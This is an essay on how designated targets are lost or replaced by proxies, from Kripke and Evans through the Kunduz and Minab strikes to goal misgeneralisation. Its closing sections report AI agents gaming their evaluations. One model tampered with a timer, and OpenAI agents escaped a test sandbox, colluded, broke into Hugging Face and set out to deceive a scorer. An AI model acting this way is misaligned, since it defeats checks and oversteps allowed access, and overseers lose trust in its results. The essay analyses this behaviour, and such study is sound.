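Saul Kripke's "Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference" (1977) describes two people who see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. Kripke calls Jones the semantic referent, because the name is his. Smith is the speaker's referent, because he is the man the speakers wanted to talk about. Kripke explains the difference by saying that each speaker has a general intention to use "Jones" for Jones and a specific intention, on this occasion, to talk about the man with the rake. The speakers believe that both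 intentions concern the same man.

Kripke used this to question whether Donnellan had discovered anything about what descriptions mean. He argued that even in an invented language where a description could only mean "whoever fits", people would sometimes use one to talk about somebody who did not fit it. Philosophers still disagree about this, but the dispute doesn't affect handoffs, because both sides accept that what a speaker has in mind can differ from what her words pick out. A human assistant sent to fetch Jones might follow the speaker's gaze and bring back Smith. A seeker has no access to the gaze, and a language model can work out whom the speaker meant only if the surrounding text indicates it.

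Names raise a further problem because people keep using them long after they are given. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke described how someone names a thing, in a kind of baptism, and others pass the name on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone far along the chain can refer to the thing while knowing almost nothing about it.

Gareth Evans objected in "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973) that a name's reference can change even when every speaker in such a chain means to use the name as the previous one did. According to the history he relied on, "Madagascar" was originally a corrupted name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood sailors and applied it to the island. He meant to use the name as they did, but it now names the island. Kripke accepted that the present use is so widespread that it overrides the older connection.

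Evans proposed that a name refers, roughly, to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. Once travellers had mapped and described the island, it was the source of most of what people believed about "Madagascar".

We can try Evans's proposal on a tracker's template, which is also a body of information with a source. Suppose the tracker that blends 10% of each new patch into its template switches from the truck to a lookalike. After seven images, which take less than a quarter of a second at 30 images a second, the truck's share of the template is 0.9^7, or about 48%. On a crude reading, where the dominant source is the one that supplied the most, the template then stands for the lookalike. Evans did not measure dominance by quantity alone, and he allowed that a speaker's reasons for being interested in a thing could affect the weighting. The operator's reasons would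 favour the truck, but the tracker has no record of them.

### The qua problem

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny discussed a further difficulty in *Language and Reality* (1987). Someone who names a cat Nana while looking at her is also looking at the cat's face, and at a few seconds of the cat's life. Something has to make "Nana" the name of the whole animal for as long as she lives, rather than of the face or those few seconds. The difficulty is worse for words that name kinds of thing, since anyone who points at a tiger to explain the word is also pointing at a mammal and an animal. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the namer could be picking out the thing *as* a cat, *as* a face, or as something else.

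Devitt and Sterelny answer that the namer must, at some level, be thinking of the thing under a general category such as "animal". This has two drawbacks. It lets some description back into a theory designed to show that names work without it. It also implies that if the category is wrong, for example because the "animal" was really a shadow, the name picks out nothing.

A click on a vehicle raises the qua problem. The pixel under the cursor belongs to the vehicle, but the driver is sitting just behind that point and both are on a particular patch of ground. The operator may want any of the three. While the vehicle is parked with the driver inside, all three share one position on the screen, so a machine built to follow the vehicle, one built to follow the driver and one built to stay with the ground could all show her the same box. The machines behave differently once the driver gets out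 and the vehicle moves off.

This problem also arises in computer vision. Kirillov and colleagues, who introduced Meta's original *Segment Anything* model in 2023, noted that a point on a shirt may indicate either the shirt or the person wearing it. Their model can therefore outline a whole object, a part, or a part of that part in response to one click. If nobody chooses among the outlines, it keeps the one it rates highest, as SAM 2 does. Some category then settles what the click picks out, as Devitt and Sterelny said it must, but that category comes from the training data and the scoring rule, so it may not be the one the person had in mind.

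Typing "the truck" instead of clicking would rule out the driver and the ground as targets. It would still leave open whether a trailer counts as part of the truck, and which part the machine should follow if somebody unhitches the trailer. People rarely settle such questions in advance because they can usually rely on each other to ask or guess sensibly.

### Four kinds of reference failure

These examples suggest four ways that reference can fail. At the moment of designation, an attempt to pick something out may pick out nothing, several things without deciding between them, or one thing that the principal didn't mean. If it picks out the right thing, the machine may still come to pursue something else later. None of these philosophers drew up this list, though each kind of failure is close to one of their examples.

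First, the designation may pick out *nothing*. A seeker arrives over a field after the truck has left, or an agent looks for a file that nobody created. The principal can notice this if the machine reports that it found no match. But a tracker that takes the best-scoring patch will always find a match, because some patch of even an empty field resembles the truck most. Whether she finds out therefore depends largely on the minimum score an engineer set for a match. Something like this may also happen with fictional names, as when AI agents in 2026 attacked real companies instead of the fictional ones in a test.

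A designation can also pick out the wrong object from the start. The operator sees a grey truck, mistakenly believes it is the one that left the depot, and draws the tracking box around it. Confirming the lock does not help, because the box is where she meant to put it and the tracker has no information about which truck left the depot. To discover the error, she needs evidence that doesn't depend on her belief, such as a number plate that doesn't match or a report from somebody who watched the road.

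In another kind of failure, *the referent changes after designation*. The tracker starts on the right truck and later follows a lookalike, much as the name "Madagascar" passed from one place to another. No check before the handoff could have revealed this failure, because nothing was wrong yet. If the operator is still watching and both trucks are in view, she may see the box jump. If she looks away while they are behind the trees, she will return to a box around a grey truck, as she expects. She won't be able to detect the switch from the match score either.

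Finally, the designation may be *indeterminate*, as with the click on the vehicle. While the vehicle, the driver and the ground stay together, the operator cannot see this on the screen, and she may not realize she has left anything open. The machine's engineers could tell her what it would do if they separated. But there may be no fact about which of them she picked out, because she may not have decided. She could discover the open question by asking, before the handoff, what the machine will do if the driver gets out.

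A single incident can involve more than one of these failures, and an executor's response to one can produce another.

### Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, counts 42 dead. General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, summarised the military's investigation that November, and US Central Command published a redacted report in April 2016. The executor was a human crew, so investigators could establish how the crew interpreted the designation.

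The intended target was a headquarters of the Afghan intelligence service, which Taliban fighters had reportedly occupied. Afghan forces gave its coordinates to an American special forces commander on the ground, and his team passed them to the aircraft. The coordinates were correct. But the crew believed someone had fired a missile at them, so they had moved to a more distant orbit, where their sensors were less accurate. When they entered the coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field more than 300 metres from the headquarters.

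The crew knew that an empty field could not be the target, so they looked for the nearest large building. The one they found roughly matched the description the Afghan forces had supplied, but it was the hospital. According to the investigation, the crew could not see any sign of its protected status in the dark.

Donnellan's distinction closely fits what happened. The Afghan forces used the description referentially, to help somebody else find a particular building they had in mind. The crew did not know that building, so they could only use the description attributively, for whatever large building near the field fitted it. This might have worked if only one building had fitted, but a rough description of a large compound can easily fit two.

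The coordinates picked out the headquarters throughout, so the designation never failed. The crew's representation of the target failed, first by picking out nothing and then, after they repaired it, by picking out the wrong building. The repair also removed the evidence of the original failure. While the sensors pointed at a field, everybody on board could tell that something was wrong. Once the sensors pointed at a building that fitted the description, the crew seemed to have solved the problem.

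The crew had another chance to notice the error when the aircraft returned to its original orbit and the same coordinates lined up correctly with the headquarters. They now had two candidates, one from the coordinates and one from the description, and they relied on the description. They also saw no hostile activity at the hospital. Investigators judged that the conflicting coordinates and the lack of hostile activity should both have counted against the identification.

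The principal, the American commander on the ground, was in a worse position to notice the mistake because he could see neither the hospital nor the headquarters. When he heard the crew's account of a building, he could compare it only with the same description. A minute before firing, the crew sent a higher headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack, which were the hospital's. The staff there had access to a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody matched the coordinates to the list. The crew did not have the list, because they had taken off early and a communications fault kept them from receiving it in flight. Médecins Sans Frontières telephoned an American officer about twelve minutes after the firing began, but the aircraft had already stopped firing by the time the command understood what had happened.

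A simple seeker with a strict threshold might have done better over the field, because it would have found no match and given up. The crew continued because they understood that there had to be a target somewhere and wanted to be useful. Unlike a seeker, an executor that can reason about what its principal probably meant can correct a slightly wrong designation. But it can also choose a target of its own when it should report that it found none.

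### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, American missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cites Iranian state media's higher count of 168 children and 14 teachers.

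There is still no public final report. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story from mid-October, reported that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Unnamed sources said senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Almost everything known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the final report could change that account. Even the number of missiles is uncertain. Officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described two, while an earlier legal analysis, Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), counted three.

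The history of the site is better established, because anyone can examine the satellite images. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2013 image that shows the school building inside the compound of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 a fence separated it from the base, and it had its own entrance. The Los Angeles Times reports that a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In December 2025, two months before the strike, dozens of people were in the courtyard, apparently playing.

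According to the preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still classified the building as part of the base, and officers at US Central Command used that data to create the coordinates. One intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

This case is harder to classify than Kunduz. The coordinates picked out a building, and the missiles hit that building. If the officers meant "this building, whatever it is", they referred to it successfully but had a false belief about it. But nobody would have chosen the building on those terms, because the officers wanted to hit part of a naval base. If they meant "the part of the base at this location", in Donnellan's attributive sense, they picked out nothing, because the base no longer had a part there.

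Devitt and Sterelny's answer to the qua problem also suggests that the designation was empty. In their theory, a mistaken category can stop a name from attaching to anything, and the officers had wrongly categorized the building as a "military facility". Coordinates don't depend on a category, so they can't fail this way. They give a position on the Earth's surface, and remain usable even when everything that made the position worth choosing is gone.

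The classification also depends on when the designation took place. If it was when an analyst first entered the building in the database, the entry may well have been right, and the building's use changed afterwards. This would resemble the picture on Kaplan's wall, except that in Minab the same building stayed in place. If the designation took place when officers created the coordinates for the strike, it was wrong from the start. The later date seems better, because that was when people committed to the building as a target and could still check it again. On that reading, the designation failed when it was made, because the building's use had changed years earlier.

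Just Security mentions a precedent, the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, for which the United States reportedly relied on an outdated map. Maps and databases are designations that people make for others to use later, so the user may not know when anyone last checked the target.

In Minab, the principal could have noticed a great deal, because the school operated openly and commercial satellites had photographed it for years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) points out that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. It is difficult to establish what information the officers had, because the accounts are hard to reconcile.

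The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. But images of that age should have shown it, because the fence was up by 2016 and the painted walls were visible in 2018. Perhaps the officials' images were older than reported, or they showed the building but nobody had labelled it as a school.

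The accounts of the software are also hard to reconcile. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it wasn't clear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

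Both accounts could be true if they concern different software or different people. The difference matters for judging what the principal could have noticed. Officers who wrongly assumed that a machine was checking the age of the data had a reason, though a poor one, to think the data was current when no warning appeared, while officers who dismissed a warning had no such reason. Investigators should be able to settle this in the final report, since software of this kind would normally keep records of the warnings it displays.

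Haste made either mistake more likely. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said Maven had helped cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error.

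Just Security raises the possibility that the software made the old classification seem more reliable than it was. An operator makes a similar mistake when she takes a match score of 1.00 as the probability that she has the right truck. A target from a system with 150 data sources looks well supported, even if its status as a target depends on a single entry that nobody has updated. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for signs that should disqualify it, according to a person familiar with the work.

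The sensors at Kunduz showed an empty field, which anyone could see was wrong, but the coordinates for Minab led to a building of about the right sort, exactly where the database placed it. Checking the coordinates against the database would therefore have confirmed them every time. Only a fresh look at the site, or the 2019 note, could have revealed the error. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to call the Minab strike a war crime, but that judgement depends on legal intent and the duty to verify as well as on what the coordinates picked out.

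### Whether a machine can refer

Some readers will object to applying theories of reference to machines. Kaplan intended to refer to something when he pointed at the wall, and so did the people who talked about the man with the rake. A tracker has no such intention when it uses its template, and a language model arguably has none when it uses words. If reference requires an intention to refer, then a machine cannot refer, and it is hard to see how its reference could fail.

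Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply to the closely related argument that a system trained only on strings of symbols can never connect those symbols to the world. They begin with a contrast adapted from Hilary Putnam. Some ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a student taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, whereas the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that produces the sentence is more like Luke or more like the ants.

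Luke is connected to Peano by the history of the name, which runs from Peano through other people's use of it to a sentence that Luke read. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that this is the only sentence he has read about Peano, and that it was false. Luke has never met Peano and couldn't tell him apart from Gödel. If Luke's beliefs fixed the referent, "Peano" in his message would mean Gödel, who fits them, but it plainly means Peano.

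This is externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In his best-known argument for it, Putnam imagines a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but were referring to different liquids. Other people can also help determine what a speaker's word refers to. Somebody who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm", because he defers to people who can.

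A language model's training text has the same sort of history, since people who were talking about Peano wrote the sentences that contain his name. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the important question is whether the model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They take its apparently ordinary use of language as some evidence that it does, but don't claim to have settled the matter. They also accept that a model trained on many communities' writing might inherit several uses of a word, which could leave the word's reference partly indeterminate. They add that the same is plausibly true of people, on a smaller scale.

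The objection about intentions is harder to answer. Mandelkern and Linzen reject a demanding version of it, on which a speaker refers to whatever fits the beliefs she intends to express, and Luke's case refutes that version. But Kripke's own account contains a more modest requirement, that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. If reference requires even this much intention, the history of the training text is not enough, and we have to decide whether a language model can have such an intention. Training does make a model keep using words as other people use them, which is at least part of what the intention is for. Whether that is enough seems to be an open question.

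Mandelkern and Linzen also ask only whether a model's *words* refer. They set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them, which Kripke calls speaker's reference. Someone who says the machine intends nothing could accept everything they say about words and still deny that the machine has anything in mind.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also defend machine content on externalist grounds, but they think the existing theories fit human beings too closely. Their example is a neural network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the calculations, which don't help, because nothing in them refers to credit. The same program, trained on different data, could have estimated people's political affiliation. Its designers had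 trained it to reproduce scores that human credit assessors had given in millions of old cases.

Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that this causal history gives the output its meaning. They take Kripke's idea of a baptism, remove the parts that only a human speaker could perform, and look for what a neural network has in their place. Their account doesn't require SmartCredit to intend anything. But it depends on a decision about which features of human reference are essential and which are accidents of how people do it, and a critic could reasonably say that intention is essential.

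Their approach suits a tracker better than Mandelkern and Linzen's does. A tracker uses no words and belongs to no linguistic community, but its template has a causal history that goes back to light from the truck in the operator's box. This history gives an externalist some reason to say that the template is about that truck. It doesn't solve the qua problem, because the same light also came from the truck's cab and roof.

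### Whether the argument needs machine reference

The comparison between handoffs and AI agents mostly doesn't depend on whether machines can refer to things. To identify a reference failure, we need to know what the principal meant and what the executor's representation leads it to act on. The principal is a person, and if anyone can refer to things, people can. The executor only has to respond causally to some objects and not others. If a sorting machine misreads a postcode and sends a parcel to Leeds instead of London, the sender can complain that it went to the wrong city without deciding whether the machine was referring to Leeds.

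The Kunduz and Minab cases support this. The human crew over Kunduz could refer to things as well as anyone, but they still settled on the wrong building. At Minab, the coordinates were already wrong before any missile received them. Deciding whether a missile can refer would not change the explanation of either failure.

Machine reference starts to matter when an AI agent produces its own designations. An agent may divide up a task and tell a second agent to "clear the test database", or report to its user that it has done so. Suppose the first agent has confused the test database with the customer database. If its words refer as a person's do, the instruction picks out the test database, although the agent's internal record tracks the customer database. This gap would be like the one between Jones and Smith. The second agent will clear the right database, by luck, if it follows the words,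 but the wrong one if it follows a file path that the first agent attached.

The agent's report to the user raises the same issue. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, "I have cleared the test database" would be a false statement about the test database. A sceptic would say that it is a string of symbols that the user takes for a statement. Either would advise her to check both databases.

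## Proxy substitution

A principal can designate the right object, and the executor can still pursue something else while that object is in plain view. This often happens because the executor works from a proxy, a measurable stand-in that usually accompanies what the principal meant. Executors need proxies because no sensor measures "the truck she meant" and no program directly measures "working software". In proxy substitution, the executor pursues the proxy even where it doesn't accompany what the principal meant.

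Heat-seeking missiles are the best-known example. Early ones steered towards infrared radiation, which jet engines emit strongly, because they could not recognise an aircraft. This worked fairly well against a cold sky, where the aircraft was usually the strongest source, though some missiles steered towards the sun. Aircraft then began to carry flares, which emit more infrared than the engine, and many missiles followed the flares instead. Later seekers use additional features to tell aircraft from flares, and flare makers have tried to imitate some of those features.

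### A test that separates it from reference failure

A missile can miss the intended aircraft because it follows a flare or because somebody aimed it at the wrong aircraft. One can distinguish these errors by presenting the executor with both the true object and a substitute that scores better on the proxy. If the executor pursues the substitute, it is pursuing the proxy.

The test requires a correct designation. If the operator boxed the wrong truck, a tracker that stays on that truck is following her instruction, and the failure is one of reference. The true object must also be present, because a seeker that homes in on a bush in an empty field might have tracked the truck if there had been one. Someone must also know which object is the true one without consulting the score, for example from a number plate.

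An engineer can tell from the result what to repair. If the executor chooses the true object, better designations should prevent the error. If it chooses the substitute, even a perfect designation won't help, and the engineer has to change what the executor measures.

The tracker with the four-pixel template fails this test because it scored the lookalike above the true object. This proxy substitution also caused a reference failure, since the tracker's representation now leads it to the wrong truck. At Minab, there was a reference failure without any substitute outscoring the true target. Proxy substitution can also happen without a reference failure. For example, an AI agent asked to improve a report might make it longer because long reports tend to get good marks. The agent has the right report but is pursuing the wrong property of it.

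Researchers use almost the same test on reward models, which score a language model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a flawed one of the same length, structure and tone. The flawed answer might cite an authority that doesn't support its claim, or omit a necessary caveat. If a reward model prefers the flawed answer, length can't be the reason, which narrows down the proxy it is following. But getting all 1,203 pairs right would show only that the model avoids the proxies tested in the set.

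### Why a wider search makes a fixed proxy worse

The same proxy can work well in a small area and badly in a large one. Suppose a criterion accepts 95% of true objects and 1% of others, and the area searched contains one true object and N others. The search produces on average 0.95 true matches and 0.01N false ones, so the true object's share of the expected matches is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01N).

| Other objects | Expected true matches | Expected false matches | Share that is true |
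|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.1 | about 90% |
| 200 | 0.95 | 2 | about 32% |
| 9,000 | 0.95 | 90 | about 1% |

The calculation assumes that the true object is always in the area, that there is only one, and that both acceptance rates stay the same as the search widens. The last assumption can fail, because a wider search might take in a car park full of similar trucks, which would raise the false acceptance rate, or open water with nothing like a truck in it, which would lower it.

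The table also gives shares of *expected* matches, which differ a little from the chance of success in a single search. If the other objects match independently and the executor picks one match at random, it picks the true object among 200 others about 41% of the time, not 32%. The pooled figure is lower because searches with many false matches count more heavily in it.

A tracker that picks the highest-scoring object needs a different calculation from one that picks at random. Suppose each of the N other objects independently has a 1% chance of outscoring the true one. The true object then comes top with probability 0.99^N, which is about 90% for 10 others, 13% for 200 and practically zero for 9,000.

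Keeping the 90% share among 9,000 others would require a criterion that accepts only one other object in 90,000, which is 900 times stricter. Searching a smaller area is usually easier, and the Pentagon's clause on lock-on-after-launch munitions follows this approach. A criterion tested among ten objects and then used among thousands would fail badly, even if every measurement from the test was accurate.

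### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

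| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The best match among 200 vehicles owes part of its score to a lucky angle |
| Extremal | At extreme values the usual relationship no longer holds | The strongest heat source in the sky is the sun |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the thing it indicated | An agent deletes the failing tests, and the program still doesn't work |
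| Adversarial | Somebody else exploits the proxy for their own ends | An aircraft drops a flare |

The regressional variant is the mildest, and it affects every proxy that has any error. Suppose a score is the sum of true likeness and luck, which are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of any candidate's lead over the typical score is luck. The candidate with the highest score is still the best bet, but it is not as good as its score suggests.

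The wider-search calculation is closest to the regressional variant, since more candidates mean more accidental matches. But this can happen even if the executor does nothing to raise the score. The number of candidates around the true object grows while the criterion stays the same, so a statistician would probably call it a base-rate effect rather than Goodhart's law.

The variants call for different remedies. Averaging over several images reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't help against a flare, which looks hot in every image. A seeker that ignores anything hotter than an engine would avoid the sun and hotter flares, but a cooler flare could still fool it.

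### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's blog post *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives reasons to think that people can't cure proxy substitution by telling the machine which results they like. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so he ranks that world as highly as the others. Even if the machine does show him some mass graves, probably in pictures of news broadcasts, and he ranks them low, it may learn only that he prefers unreported genocides to reported ones.

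The argument has four premises:

1. People value things in their own model of the world, such as other people, which they infer from what they see and hear.
2. They care about how those things actually are, and not just about their own estimate.
3. Those things may have no counterpart in the machine's model, or in the world.
4. People's feedback depends on their estimates, because they have no other access to the things themselves.

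If all four hold, feedback on appearances does not point to the things that people value.

In support of the first premise, Wentworth notes that people's values are about what statisticians call latent variables, quantities that a model infers and never observes, rather than about raw light reaching the eye. For example, we can see that someone is smiling but have to infer that they are happy. The second premise is easiest to accept when the person who wants something will never learn whether it happened. Someone may want a man who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily, even though she will never find out whether he is.

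His example for the third premise is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to what she wants. Depression is a less exotic example, since some psychologists think of it as a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. A machine might therefore model every symptom without having a single variable for depression.

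The fourth premise is easier to analyse if we model the person as an ideal decision-maker, who chooses the action a that maximises E[u(X) | do(a)], the expected value of u if she does a. Here u is her utility, a number for how good an outcome is, and X stands for all the variables in her model, including the latent ones. Averaging u over the latent variables, given her action and what she observes, produces a new utility function that depends only on actions and observations. A person with this new function would make exactly the same choices, so her choices can't show whether she wants people to be happy or only to look happy to her.

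An operator gives this kind of feedback when she confirms a lock. She would confirm a box around a lookalike just as readily if she mistook it for the truck she had chosen, so a tracker trained on her confirmations would learn to select whatever looks to her like the right truck.

Asking people to rank actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee everything an action will do, and some actions may not fit their model of the world at all. Wentworth points out that someone from an earlier age could not have judged a plan involving genetic engineering. A machine that plans with the person's model inherits her mistakes, but the things she values may not be defined in the machine's own model. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world or in another model, if any, correspond to the ones in hers, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth doesn't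 think this is always hopeless. Trees form a pattern that even an alien with a very different model would find useful for prediction, so "tree" probably corresponds to something.

The most serious objection in the replies is that a capable machine will understand what people mean by ordinary words, so it will already have found the variables that correspond to theirs, and people can pick those variables out by speaking to it. He answered with the example of a machine trained to maximise how often he presses a button. He offers to press the button in return for a design for a fusion generator. The machine may know exactly what he wants and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button. His critic replied that this is a different problem. An alien could come to share our concept of happiness after a long conversation and still not care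 about happiness at all, in which case the problem is the alien's motivation rather than the pointer.

The critic seems to be right that these are two problems. The first looks much easier than it did in 2020, because language models now use words like "happy" and "depressed" much as people do. Their internal variables may still differ from ours in unfamiliar cases, but the ghost example no longer seems the most pressing one. The objection doesn't undermine the argument about feedback, which concerns what training rewards, whatever the machine understands.

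Another reply is that the third premise poses little threat. People often learn that something they cared about doesn't exist as they had imagined it, and they revise their values without a crisis. A machine could learn how they would want such revisions to go, and follow that. Someone can want more tables even if tables don't appear in fundamental physics. The reply is persuasive about tables, but less so about someone whose whole moral outlook rests on keeping her ancestors' ghosts content, and who wouldn't trust her own first reaction to learning that there are none.

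A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* objected that the post treats a person's model of the world as fixed, even though people learn. The reviewer proposed instead that a person's values attach to a coarse picture of the world that leaves many details open. Each detailed hypothesis she might come to believe includes a translation back into the coarse picture, so her values apply whichever hypothesis turns out to be true. This gives a definite meaning to valuing things she can't observe. But the coarse picture never changes, so the proposal helps only where that picture is roughly right.

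Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, argues that a machine should adopt the person's starting beliefs along with her values, since otherwise it may make plans she has no reason to trust. Many readers find this alarming because human beliefs are often bad. Demski answers that the machine should use the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, but someone still has to work out what those are.

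### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments in 2021 and 2022 produced small, clear cases in which the feedback was correct but the learned goal was wrong. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, which first appeared in 2021. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, to train an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin.

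In training, the coin was always at the far right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, jumping over the obstacles as skilfully as before. This is almost a pure example of the side-by-side test, with the coin as the true object and the end wall as the substitute. The agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers had moved it in even a small share of the training levels.

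In another of their experiments, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem. It is hard to call this an error, because the reward during training did not specify whether colour or shape mattered, just as an operator's click does not specify whether the target is the vehicle or the driver.

Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind added more cases in 2022. One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too. It kept following even as its reward fell, which would have given an agent pursuing the reward a good reason to stop.

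These were small networks in simple worlds, far from today's language models, but they show that correct feedback isn't enough to teach the true goal when a proxy and that goal always occur together in training.

### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, the agent gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The CoinRun agent lost reward by running past the coin, so it was not reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses the term for exploits aimed at a reward or measuring mechanism, and treats it as closely related to specification gaming, the broader category of behavior that meets an objective as literally stated but doesn't achieve its purpose.

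METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported many examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, sometimes by tampering with the timer that measured how fast its program ran. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in less than 1% of runs. METR suggested this might be because the model could see the scoring code in the first set but usually couldn't in the second. When asked ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 answered no every time.

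Later in 2025, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini構 introduced *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by violating what the user asked for. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the tasks in one version. It cheated much less when it could stop and report the problem.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning encourages proxy substitution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model that had further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, gives the exploit rates as 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. It calls the comparison suggestive, which seems about right for a single pair of models that are now well over a year old.

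It is harder to establish how often the newest models do this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (August 2026) considers current methods of measurement underdeveloped, partly because they often rely on another language model to read an agent's reasoning afterwards and judge whether it cheated. That judge also relies on proxies. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against inferring a general trend from rates on different tests, since the rates depend on factors such as whether the agent could inspect the scoring code. The behaviour has clearly not disappeared. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies.

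### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions (SC Media, *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*). In August, researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

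In each task, an agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and hand in a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The flag was the proxy for the break-in. Many tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. The agents soon found that they could work out the flags without breaking in, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, so they set out to deceive it. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about the scorer.

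OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents expected. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days pursuing a proxy, trying to defeat a check that existed only in their representation of the test.

This reading has better support than the first one. Many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution, so searching for one would have made little sense to them. This reading also rests on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. But the investigators couldn't read all of that text themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. They found that these agents were often unreliable. One investigator half-seriously called the work a "slop-vestigation" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026).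 The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

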